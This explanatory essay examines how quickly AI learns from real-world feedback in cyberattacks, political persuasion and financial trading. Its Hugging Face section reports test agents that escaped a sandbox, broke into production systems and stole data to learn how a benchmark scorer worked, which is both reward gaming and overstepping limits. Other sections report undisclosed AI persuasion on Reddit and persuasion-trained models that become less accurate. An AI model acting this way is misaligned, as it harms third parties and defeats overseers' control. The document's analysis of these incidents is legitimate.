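In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google describes the first attacker it has caught with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI produced. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

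AI is also finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. According to Garrity, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its Project Glasswing, in which Claude searches software for flaws, but only 126 of them had led to entries in the public catalog. Some of this gap is presumably because maintainers need time to confirm a finding and write a patch, much as human review held up new code in the companies described earlier. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 published flaws that researchers credit to AI, about the same rate as for all flaws.

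That low rate may help explain why faster exploit writing has not yet produced a wave of attacks. Attackers ignore nearly 99% of published flaws, so a shortage of exploits may not be what limits them. They may have too few people to carry out attacks, or enough easy targets already. Garrity considers the effect of AI real but modest and the warnings exaggerated. However, his data end in June 2026, evidence of attacks often surfaces long after a flaw is published, and few outsiders had access to the strongest models at the time. The data are good evidence against a sudden jump in early 2026, but they tell us little about later months.

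### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a long series of trials on the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit known flaws. As in Anthropic's test, the developers had reduced the models' tendency to refuse. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face.

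Hugging Face later recovered records of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives their number for each day, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first and last steps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, give the dates for OpenAI's side.

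| July 2026 | Recovered actions | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | First recovered action, at 02:28 UTC |
| 10 | 1,135 | |
| 11 | 7,677 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 | 3,892 | |
| 13 | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 16 or 17 | | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
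| 19 | | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learns that it has already done so, and realizes that its own agents were the intruders |
| 21 | | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

The 17,613 actions averaged about 160 an hour over four and a half days, and the rate was 320 an hour on the busiest day. Most of them failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's engineers, who say such agents can test more paths than earlier attackers and replace a failed path faster. According to Willison, the agents gained administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's clusters, or groups of servers, in less than 13 hours.

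The rate of 160 actions an hour is a combined total for many agents, so it doesn't show how long one agent took to learn from a failure and try again. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI asked to study the incident, counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. If the actions were spread evenly, each agent would have taken about one every four hours. Each active agent probably worked much faster than that, because the agents joined gradually and the records are incomplete.

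OpenAI used the ExploitGym score as a proxy for hacking skill, but its agents put their effort into the score itself. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the agents were after solutions to the ExploitGym tasks and had taken some from Hugging Face's production database. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and, as Forlini reports, found instead that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks but expected the automatic scorer to reject them. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

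### Who noticed, and when

*Detection delay* is the time between the start of an activity and its discovery by someone who can stop it. At Hugging Face it was at most two days, from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based system for sorting security alerts, and says that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company has since changed its procedures so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day.

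Two days is fast for detecting an intrusion. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Help Net Security adds that detection took about nine days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 when outsiders told them. But the agents took more than 12,000 of their recorded actions from 11 to 13 July, so even a short detection delay left time for many trials.

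OpenAI's alert came later, ten days after the first recovered action, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion and three days after the public disclosure. In its own investigation, OpenAI dated the core of the attack from 8 July and traced earlier activity to May. The company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have read everything they did, while Hugging Face had only the traces they left on its systems. Stephen Casper of Harvard said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the test appeared to be "not particularly well monitored."

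Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the incident from more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

### What could be undone

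In Anthropic's test, the only cost of a failed attempt was the computing, because the researchers could start again with a fresh copy of the machine. Hugging Face had to restore its own systems after the break-in. The company closed the flaw the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and cancelled the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, hired outside investigators and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

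All of that was possible partly because the agents had destroyed little. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. Adrien Carreira, an engineer who co-wrote the technical report, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent the cloud service a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates it. Criminals are often less careful. In one case Mandiant investigated, attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage and dozens of local backups, leaving the victim much less to restore from.

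The agents reached what Hugging Face calls a limited set of internal datasets, along with the ExploitGym solutions. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but rebuilding the servers doesn't make copied data any less useful to whoever has it. Unlike most victims of an intrusion, Hugging Face knows whose agents took the data, so it can ask OpenAI to delete every copy. It would have to trust OpenAI's answer, though, and the agents had also used an account on another company's service to store data.

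## Online persuasion: clicks, beliefs and votes

Experiments in persuasion need real people, because a campaigner can't copy a voter the way an attacker can copy a target's computer to rehearse on. The speed of these experiments depends on whether the experimenter is trying to change clicks, beliefs or votes.

Suppose a town will vote on a tax to pay for a new library, and supporters ask an AI to win people over. If the AI tests two advertisements, the clicks arrive within seconds. To find out whether an argument changed anyone's opinion, the AI has to ask people, which takes minutes, and ask them again weeks later to see whether the change lasted. The vote happens once, perhaps two years from now, and the ballot is secret. The supporters care about the vote, so clicks and stated opinions are both proxy tests.

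### Learning from clicks

Meta, the owner of Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that suggests new wordings for their ads. The first version imitated sample ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, AdLlama, which learned from the clicks on past ads.

Advertisers had often run several versions of an ad that differed only in the text. Each pair of versions shows which text drew more clicks. From many such pairs, Meta trained a *reward model*, a program that reads a text and returns a score. In the standard formula for this kind of training, if text A scores *d* points more than text B, then

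probability that A does better than B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Equal scores predict an even chance, and a lead of two points predicts that A does better 88% of the time.

Next, the language model wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model to raise its scores. Meta subtracted a penalty for length, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long, and another for drifting far from the starting model. No Facebook user takes part in this stage, so its rounds can run as fast as the computers allow. But the reward model has learned only from past clicks, and Meta still had to show the new ads to real users to learn whether they worked.

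That trial ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% (*p* = 0.03). The published standard error implies a 95% range from just under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The trial compared AdLlama with another AI model, so it didn't measure the gain over ads that people wrote themselves.

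AdLlama learned from clicks in a single round of training, which didn't include clicks on its own ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding those as a next step. The published trial therefore shows that an AI can learn from clicks, but not how fast its ads would improve if it continuously wrote them, tested them and learned from the results.

### How long a click test takes

Lehr's sample-size rule gives a rough answer for a single test. Assume that 1% of views lead to a click and that a new text raises this by 6.7%, to 1.067%. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the difference is 0.00067, so each group needs

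16 × 0.0099 / 0.00067² ≈ 353,000 views

The two groups together need about 706,000 views. A site with 10,000 views a day would collect them in about 70 days, while a platform with ten million a day would need less than two hours.

Meta's trial took much longer than two hours because Meta assigned the models to advertisers, not to individual views. Some advertisers get far more clicks than others whatever tool they use, so the trial needed many advertisers, and even 34,849 left a wide margin of error.

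Advertisers usually want purchases more than clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, but say they used them because purchases are rare, which makes the purchase rate far noisier. If one view in 10,000 led to a purchase, detecting the same 6.7% gain would take about 36 million views per group. The large platform could still run this test in a week, but the small site would need almost twenty years.

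### Measuring what people believe

A click is weak evidence of what someone thinks. To measure a change in opinion, researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, let them read or discuss something, and then ask again.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published experiments on AI persuasion. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 language models argued with UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments collected 76,977 responses, and some people took part more than once.

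Across all conditions, a conversation moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive with a method much like Meta's. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose among several draft replies. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. One small model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations produced no significant gain.

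Greater persuasiveness often came with less accuracy. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate. In the openly available models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It scored replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, so nothing in the training discouraged errors. A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded anyone, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

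The 56,283 training conversations, at nine minutes each, add up to about 350 days of talking, but the researchers could collect them within months because many people talked to the models at the same time. A smaller experiment can run in a day. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports one that ran on 10 February 2025 with 1,242 participants. Some took a quiz while a partner, either an AI or a person who could earn a bonus, tried to steer them toward a right or wrong answer. The AI succeeded more often in both directions. The researchers had to wait two more weeks to score the questions that involved forecasting events such as the weather.

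Lehr's rule also gives a rough cost for one round. Assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 1,200 conversations per group to detect a 2.3-point improvement. At 14 minutes a conversation and £12 an hour, which are typical figures for such experiments, the two groups together would take about 550 hours of participants' time and cost about £6,700. An AI could design the next experiment in minutes, but it would still have to recruit and pay new participants.

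### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing AI with skilled people. The analysis covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did. Its lead was 5.6 points over the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers, and 4.6 over debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

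The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average effect rose by one point, which could be chance.

The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. That advantage comes from fast writing rather than fast experiments, since the models didn't need to learn from one conversation to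 the next to win.

In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

### How long the effect lasts

A campaign needs opinions that last until polling day, and most of the change in these experiments did not. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers contacted participants in the contest with experts again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.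 When the donation group received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

An AI that learned from lasting changes would therefore have to wait months for the result of each test. The differences between methods would also be smaller. Suppose 14% of every effect survives, as it did for the AI in the contest with experts. A method that is 2.3 points better on the day would then be only about 0.3 points better months later. Detecting that difference would take about fifty times as many people, or some 60,000 per group instead of 1,200, and the experimenter would have to contact them all again.

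### From opinions to actions and votes

Perhaps an AI could avoid the wait by measuring opinions immediately and assuming that actions will follow. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 14,779 people in the UK in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. After talking to an AI about a cause, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

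The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation, for 15 conditions. Across them, the correlation between how much a condition changed opinions and how many signatures it produced was only 0.05, which suggests that opinions were a poor proxy for actions. In the second experiment, which compared eight sets of instructions, the correlation was 0.18, and the instructions that changed opinions most produced the fewest signatures. One possible reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

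These correlations are imprecise, however, because there were so few conditions. With 15 conditions and an observed correlation of 0.05, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The conditions in the second experiment also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The experiments cast doubt on using immediate opinions to predict what people will do, but they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

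Voting is harder still to study. Ballots are secret, so an experimenter has to compare the results of whole districts or ask people how they voted, and people may not answer truthfully. Even if experimenters could see every ballot, they would need about 40,000 voters per group to detect a one-point shift in an evenly divided election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) reports experiments before three national elections, in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025, in which an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researchers measured changes in opinions and voting intentions.

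An AI that learned only from national elections held every four years would need 40 years for ten rounds of experiments. It could run tests in hundreds of districts at once, but they would all end on the same day. By the next election, the candidates and issues would have changed, so some of what it had learned would no longer apply.

### Do fast clicks give fast control of opinion?

Some evidence suggests that a platform that learns from clicks within hours might be able to steer public opinion almost as quickly. Reward models improved results for both clicks and stated opinions, and a platform with millions of users can gather more data in a day than the persuasion researchers did in months.

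But AdLlama's trial didn't measure opinions, and an ad that people click on doesn't necessarily change their minds. The largest effects on opinion came from conversations, which in the 2025 experiments were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Participants in those experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt in all three papers that many people would have such conversations outside a paid survey.

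Clicks could help with this problem, because an AI that learned which invitations people accept could bring more of them into a conversation. Reaching more people may matter more to a campaign than being slightly more persuasive. A company that runs a popular chatbot would not need invitations, because people already talk to its chatbot about politics. But it would still lack a reliable measure of what its users believed before and after a conversation. Asking them would take their time and might make them suspicious, and guessing from what they write would give the company only another proxy.

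### Replacing people with simulations

If these experiments are slow because they need real people, an AI could try simulating the people instead. A researcher describes a person or a population to a language model and asks how they would answer. The answers arrive in seconds and cost very little. If they were accurate enough, simulated respondents would remove most of the test latency.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, expressed the accuracy of simulated poll respondents as a number of real ones. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of *r* randomly chosen people. On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were each worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, they were each worth between 7 and 49. When opinion splits 60 to 40, a poll of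 23 people is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points and a poll of 49 by about 7.

Adding more models barely helped. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone, because they mostly made the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Parallel tests on simulated people therefore add much less information than parallel tests on real people. Giving the best model real answers helped more than adding models. When it received the actual results for half the questions on a weekly US poll, its predictions for the other half became as informative as about 50 respondents, up from 31.

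Those are errors in the level of opinion, while a persuasion experiment measures the difference between two groups. If a simulator overestimates support for the library by ten points in both groups, the error cancels out. This may be why simulators have been better at predicting experimental results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. GPT-4 could not have remembered all the answers, because its training data ended before many of the studies came out, according to the later journal version.

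Even with a high correlation across such varied experiments, a simulator may not be able to choose the best of ten similar messages. The effects of those messages might differ by only a point or two, while the effects in 70 unrelated experiments presumably differ by much more. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to use simulations only to rank options, because simulations tend to exaggerate effects, and warns that even the rankings are less precise than they look.

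Simulators can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated and human groups moved in the same direction in five of six comparisons. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that some interventions had opposite effects on simulated and human subjects. It also found that attitudes and behavior were only weakly related in humans but more strongly related in the simulation. An AI that relied on such a simulator could easily miss the gap between opinions and signatures seen in the petition experiments.

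Training an AI persuader on simulated people adds the risk that it learns to persuade the simulator rather than real people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared several AI persuaders on different simulated targets, and their ranking depended on the target. An ordinary language model playing the target was too easy to persuade, even for a naive persuader.

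For now, simulations are most useful for discarding weak ideas before a test on people. If simulations let the library's supporters cut thirty candidate messages to five, the human experiment would be smaller and might take fewer rounds. The supporters would still need to test the five messages on people to find out which works, and wait months to find out whether the effect lasts. On this evidence, an AI can use click data to quickly learn to control what people click on, but the data gives it only indirect and uncertain help in changing what they believe or how they vote.

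### An experiment that nobody noticed

The participants in the paid studies knew they were taking part in research. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test AI persuasion on people who did not know, and chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a symbol called a delta. The forum therefore gives experimenters free, public feedback on which arguments worked.

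The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, covers four months, from November 2024 to March 2025, in which AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts, about nine a day. A researcher read every comment before it went up. Between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on the version, compared with 3% of human comments. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the team dropped posts that users later deleted, leaving 478, and did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters.

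Anyone on the internet could read the Reddit comments, yet the team reports that no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written them. The forum's users learned of the experiment only when the moderators announced it in late April 2025, roughly five months after the first comments. At Hugging Face, by comparison, the victim noticed the intruders within two days.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the moderators and many users condemned it because the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts had posed as people with painful histories, including a survivor of sexual assault. In one version of the experiment, an AI had guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their earlier posts.

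Deleting the comments doesn't restore anyone's earlier opinion. In the petition experiments, the researchers told all the participants afterwards what the study was about. The Zurich team could do the same for the people whose posts it had answered, but it couldn't identify everyone else who had read the comments and perhaps changed their mind without awarding a delta.

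## Trading in financial markets

A trading program receives the price of each trade within a fraction of a second, and its account balance measures its results in money. Unlike a campaigner, it doesn't have to ask people for this information. However, luck affects the balance so much that it can take years for an AI learning by trial and error to tell whether its results come from skill.

Suppose an AI suspects that shares in an umbrella maker rise when the weather forecast turns wet. It buys at £5.00 on a rainy forecast and sells the next day at £5.02. It knows its exact profit but has almost no idea what caused the rise, which could have been the forecast, a rise in the whole market, or a pension fund that happened to be buying.

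### Races won by microseconds

In the fastest trading, firms react to news that everyone can see. If the price of a US share index jumps in Chicago, offers elsewhere to sell related shares at the old price become too cheap. The first firm to accept such an offer before the seller cancels it makes a small profit. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*.

Ordinary market data identify only the winner of such a race because they omit failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used a legal request to get the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including the failed ones. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* reports that the sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the fall of 2015.

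The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. Winning one was worth about £2 on average, and in about a fifth of races the trade showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

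Trading firms can also learn quickly from experiments. A firm that entered every race in all hundred shares would see more than 50,000 results a day. To detect a one-point change in a win rate near 50%, it would need about 40,000 races with each of two versions of its software, by Lehr's sample-size rule, so it could have an answer in less than two days. But much of what makes a firm faster is equipment, such as microwave links, undersea cables and chips with the trading rules built in. A firm can test a new microwave link in days, but only after building it.

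Outsiders see little of this. According to *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), the public data feed of CME, the large Chicago futures exchange, also omits the failed attempts that would reveal a race.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Most strategies earn money far less reliably than a race winner does. Investors often judge them by the *Sharpe ratio*:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess return

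The excess return is what a strategy earns beyond a safe investment such as government bills, and the standard deviation measures how much the returns vary. A strategy that beats bills by an average of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual ratio of 1.

To judge whether luck could explain the average, statisticians divide it by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. The result is the *t-statistic*:

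*t* = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A *t* of about 2 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. A strategy with a ratio of 1 needs four years to reach that level, while one with a ratio of 8 needs about three weeks. After that time, either strategy still has only an even chance of passing, because luck pushes the observed *t* above or below its expected value. For an 80% chance, the trader has to wait about twice as long.

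| Annual Sharpe ratio | Time until expected *t* is 2 | Time for an 80% chance of *t* above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 8 | 3 weeks | 6½ weeks |

The same formula implies that one year of trading can measure a strategy's annual Sharpe ratio only to within about 2 in either direction. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found about the same uncertainty for trading agents built on language models. In simulated runs of about a year, the 95% range for the Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, so a poor agent could easily rank above an excellent one.

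Checking its balance more often, even every microsecond, doesn't help an AI learn sooner whether its strategy works. A year has about 252 trading days, so daily figures give 252 times as many observations as yearly ones, but the ratio of average return to volatility is smaller by a factor of √252 for a day than for a year, and the two effects cancel.

More bets do help, if they are independent. Suppose each bet wins or loses the same amount and the trader is right with probability *p*. After *N* bets,

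*t* ≈ (2*p* − 1) × √*N*

Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". At that rate, the *t*-statistic reaches 2 after about 17,800 bets. Someone who makes one bet per trading day would need 70 years to get there, while a firm that makes a thousand a day would need 18 days.

Even a slight connection between the bets spoils this. If every pair of bets made on the same day has a correlation of 0.01, then 1,000 of them carry only as much information as

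1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 91

independent bets, and the 18 trading days become about 195. Buying a thousand different shares is partly one large bet on the stock market. High-frequency firms escape much of this by holding each position briefly and making huge numbers of small trades. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) cites evidence that their Sharpe ratios are unusually high. An AI that picks a few shares to hold for a year, or bets on the next change in interest rates, gets only a few independent results a year however fast it thinks.

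### Why old prices mislead

A trader who can't wait four years can test a strategy on past prices. This proxy test, called a *backtest*, can finish in seconds and often gives encouraging results. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) describes eight AI agents that beat both the bank's rules-based model and a standard portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds.

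The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes earlier studies that tested language models on three to eight stocks over a few months. When other researchers extended the test to 20 years and more than 100 stocks, the advantages those studies had reported largely disappeared.

Speed is part of the problem, because faster computers let an AI test more strategies on the same price history, which increases the risk of *overfitting*, or mistaking luck in those particular years for a real pattern. Over ten years of prices, a worthless strategy has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero, but the measured ratio varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If an AI tries 1,000 unrelated worthless strategies, the best will show a ratio of about 1 and a *t* above 3, which looks like a discovery. The trader can hold back some years for a final check, but repeatedly choosing among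 strategies by their results in those years gradually overfits to them too, and new market data accumulate only in real time.

Backtests can also let in information from the future. Wang tried a simple rule on data from 2026: buy a share when a headline reports good company news, and bet against it when the news is bad. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by calendar date. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that nobody had yet. When he used the correct publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

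A language model tested on years covered by its training data may simply remember what happened. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, warns that such a model will indirectly "know the future." When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. The correlation between the model's ranking of the stocks and the real ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

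Even a clean backtest leaves out the effect of the trader's own orders. The old prices are those of a market in which the AI wasn't trading, and a large purchase would have pushed them up. Wang allows for this with a common approximation:

extra cost = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)

If the umbrella maker's shares typically move 2% a day, an order for 1% of a day's volume costs an extra 0.2%, and an order for 25% costs an extra 1%. A strategy that makes money with £10,000 may therefore lose money with £10 million, and the small trial wouldn't reveal it.

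Rivals also change the market. One study in the *AI Agent Observability in Finance* survey found that language models could predict the next day's returns from the tone of headlines, but less well as more people used such models. Unlike a varnish recipe, a trading signal often becomes harder to improve once a competitor has found it, so an AI may need years to confirm a lesson that stays true for only months.

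### AI agents with live accounts

In live trading, an AI can't have already seen the prices it is tested on, and if it trades real money, its results also include the true cost of each order. In late 2025, the AI laboratory Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies on their own. After nine days, DeepSeek V3.1 had more than doubled its money to $22,031 and Qwen3 Max had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*.

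The contest, called Alpha Arena, ended on 3 November after about two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen won with $12,231, DeepSeek finished with $10,489, and the other four models lost between 42% and 59% of their money. DeepSeek would have won by a wide margin if the contest had ended after nine days.

The ranking is almost worthless as evidence of skill, because each model competed only once and two weeks is too short to rule out luck. Over that period, a trader needs an annual Sharpe ratio of about 10 before the *t*-statistic is likely to reach 2, and very few strategies have one that high. The large losses do show that the models took large risks.

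*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) describes a similar contest among ten families of models in live currency markets. After six weeks, Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the best returns, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had substantial losses. Models that traded more did not reliably earn more. Qwen did well in both contests, but a model picked at random would have had a 30% chance of finishing in the top three of ten. A six-week trial still requires a ratio of about 6.

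Other trials were no more encouraging. In a test called DeepFund, one of nine models made money over 24 trading days. The main US share index fell 6.9% over that period, however, so an agent could have lost money just by holding shares. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models on US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and most had poor returns.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes the largest published trial, in which copies of one Qwen model traded users' real money in 3,505 accounts from 26 February to 18 March 2026. The model made a decision for each account about every five minutes, and 7.5 million decisions led to some 300,000 actions. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. The agents traded *memecoins*, which are highly speculative cryptocurrencies, and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, so buying and selling again cost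 about 4.5% before any price change.

Copies of one model tend to make the same bet when given the same market data. On 1 March, for example, 1,544 of the agents bought the same coin within an hour. The 3,505 accounts therefore provide much less information over three weeks than 3,505 separate experiments would.

The same developers then ran a second group of agents, mostly with simulated money at live prices. By late July 2026 these agents had lost a combined $217,000, and they would still have lost $148,000 if trading had been free. In one week in August, 15% of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of human customers sampled from the same exchange's leaderboard, which may have favored successful traders. The agents typically lost money on positions they held for less than an hour and gained a little on those they held for more than a day.

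A live trial can't be repeated because each trading day happens only once, so Wang returned to backtests. Headlines appeared at their true publication times, and company names and dates were hidden in half of the design. Six models traded 56 large US stocks in 91 runs covering parts of 2020, 2022 and 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models in 2026.

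None of the 91 runs had a significant *alpha*, the return left over after subtracting what an agent would have earned by holding the market and a few broad types of stock. On its own, this is weak evidence that the agents lacked skill, because a skilled agent with a ratio of 1 would show a significant alpha in only about one year out of six. The individual decisions are more informative because there were many of them. On average, they ranked at the 54th percentile against random stocks from the same industry on the same day, where an agent without skill would score 50. Two of the models earned as much without headlines. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones might do better.

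### Betting too much

An AI that learns by trading can't keep experimenting once it runs out of money. In an experiment by the investment firm Elm Wealth, AI models saw old newspaper front pages and bet on how markets had moved. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions. The models may have remembered some of those days, which would make their predictions look better than they were. Even so, they bet far too much, with average stock positions of 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a fall of 8.3% wipes out the account, and US stocks have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

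The second group of agents that Barton and colleagues studied had a similar weakness. They typically borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times their stake, whether the market was calm or volatile. Under its rules, the exchange closed 3.2% of positions because their losses had grown too large, and these positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. Users chose a setting that largely determined how much the agents borrowed, so the weakness was not due to the model alone.

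Scalable Capital, the German bank in Hong's title, requires customers to approve every trade that an AI assistant prepares. This protects them from some mistakes, but the AI can trade only as fast as they tap a button.

### Traders that learned not to compete

Learning programs can also settle on a strategy that benefits them at everyone else's expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with several traders who know something about a share's true value. If one of them buys heavily on good news, the price rises, others can infer the news and the profit shrinks. The informed traders would earn more together if all of them traded cautiously, but each is tempted to buy a little more than the others, so ordinary competition should reduce their profits.

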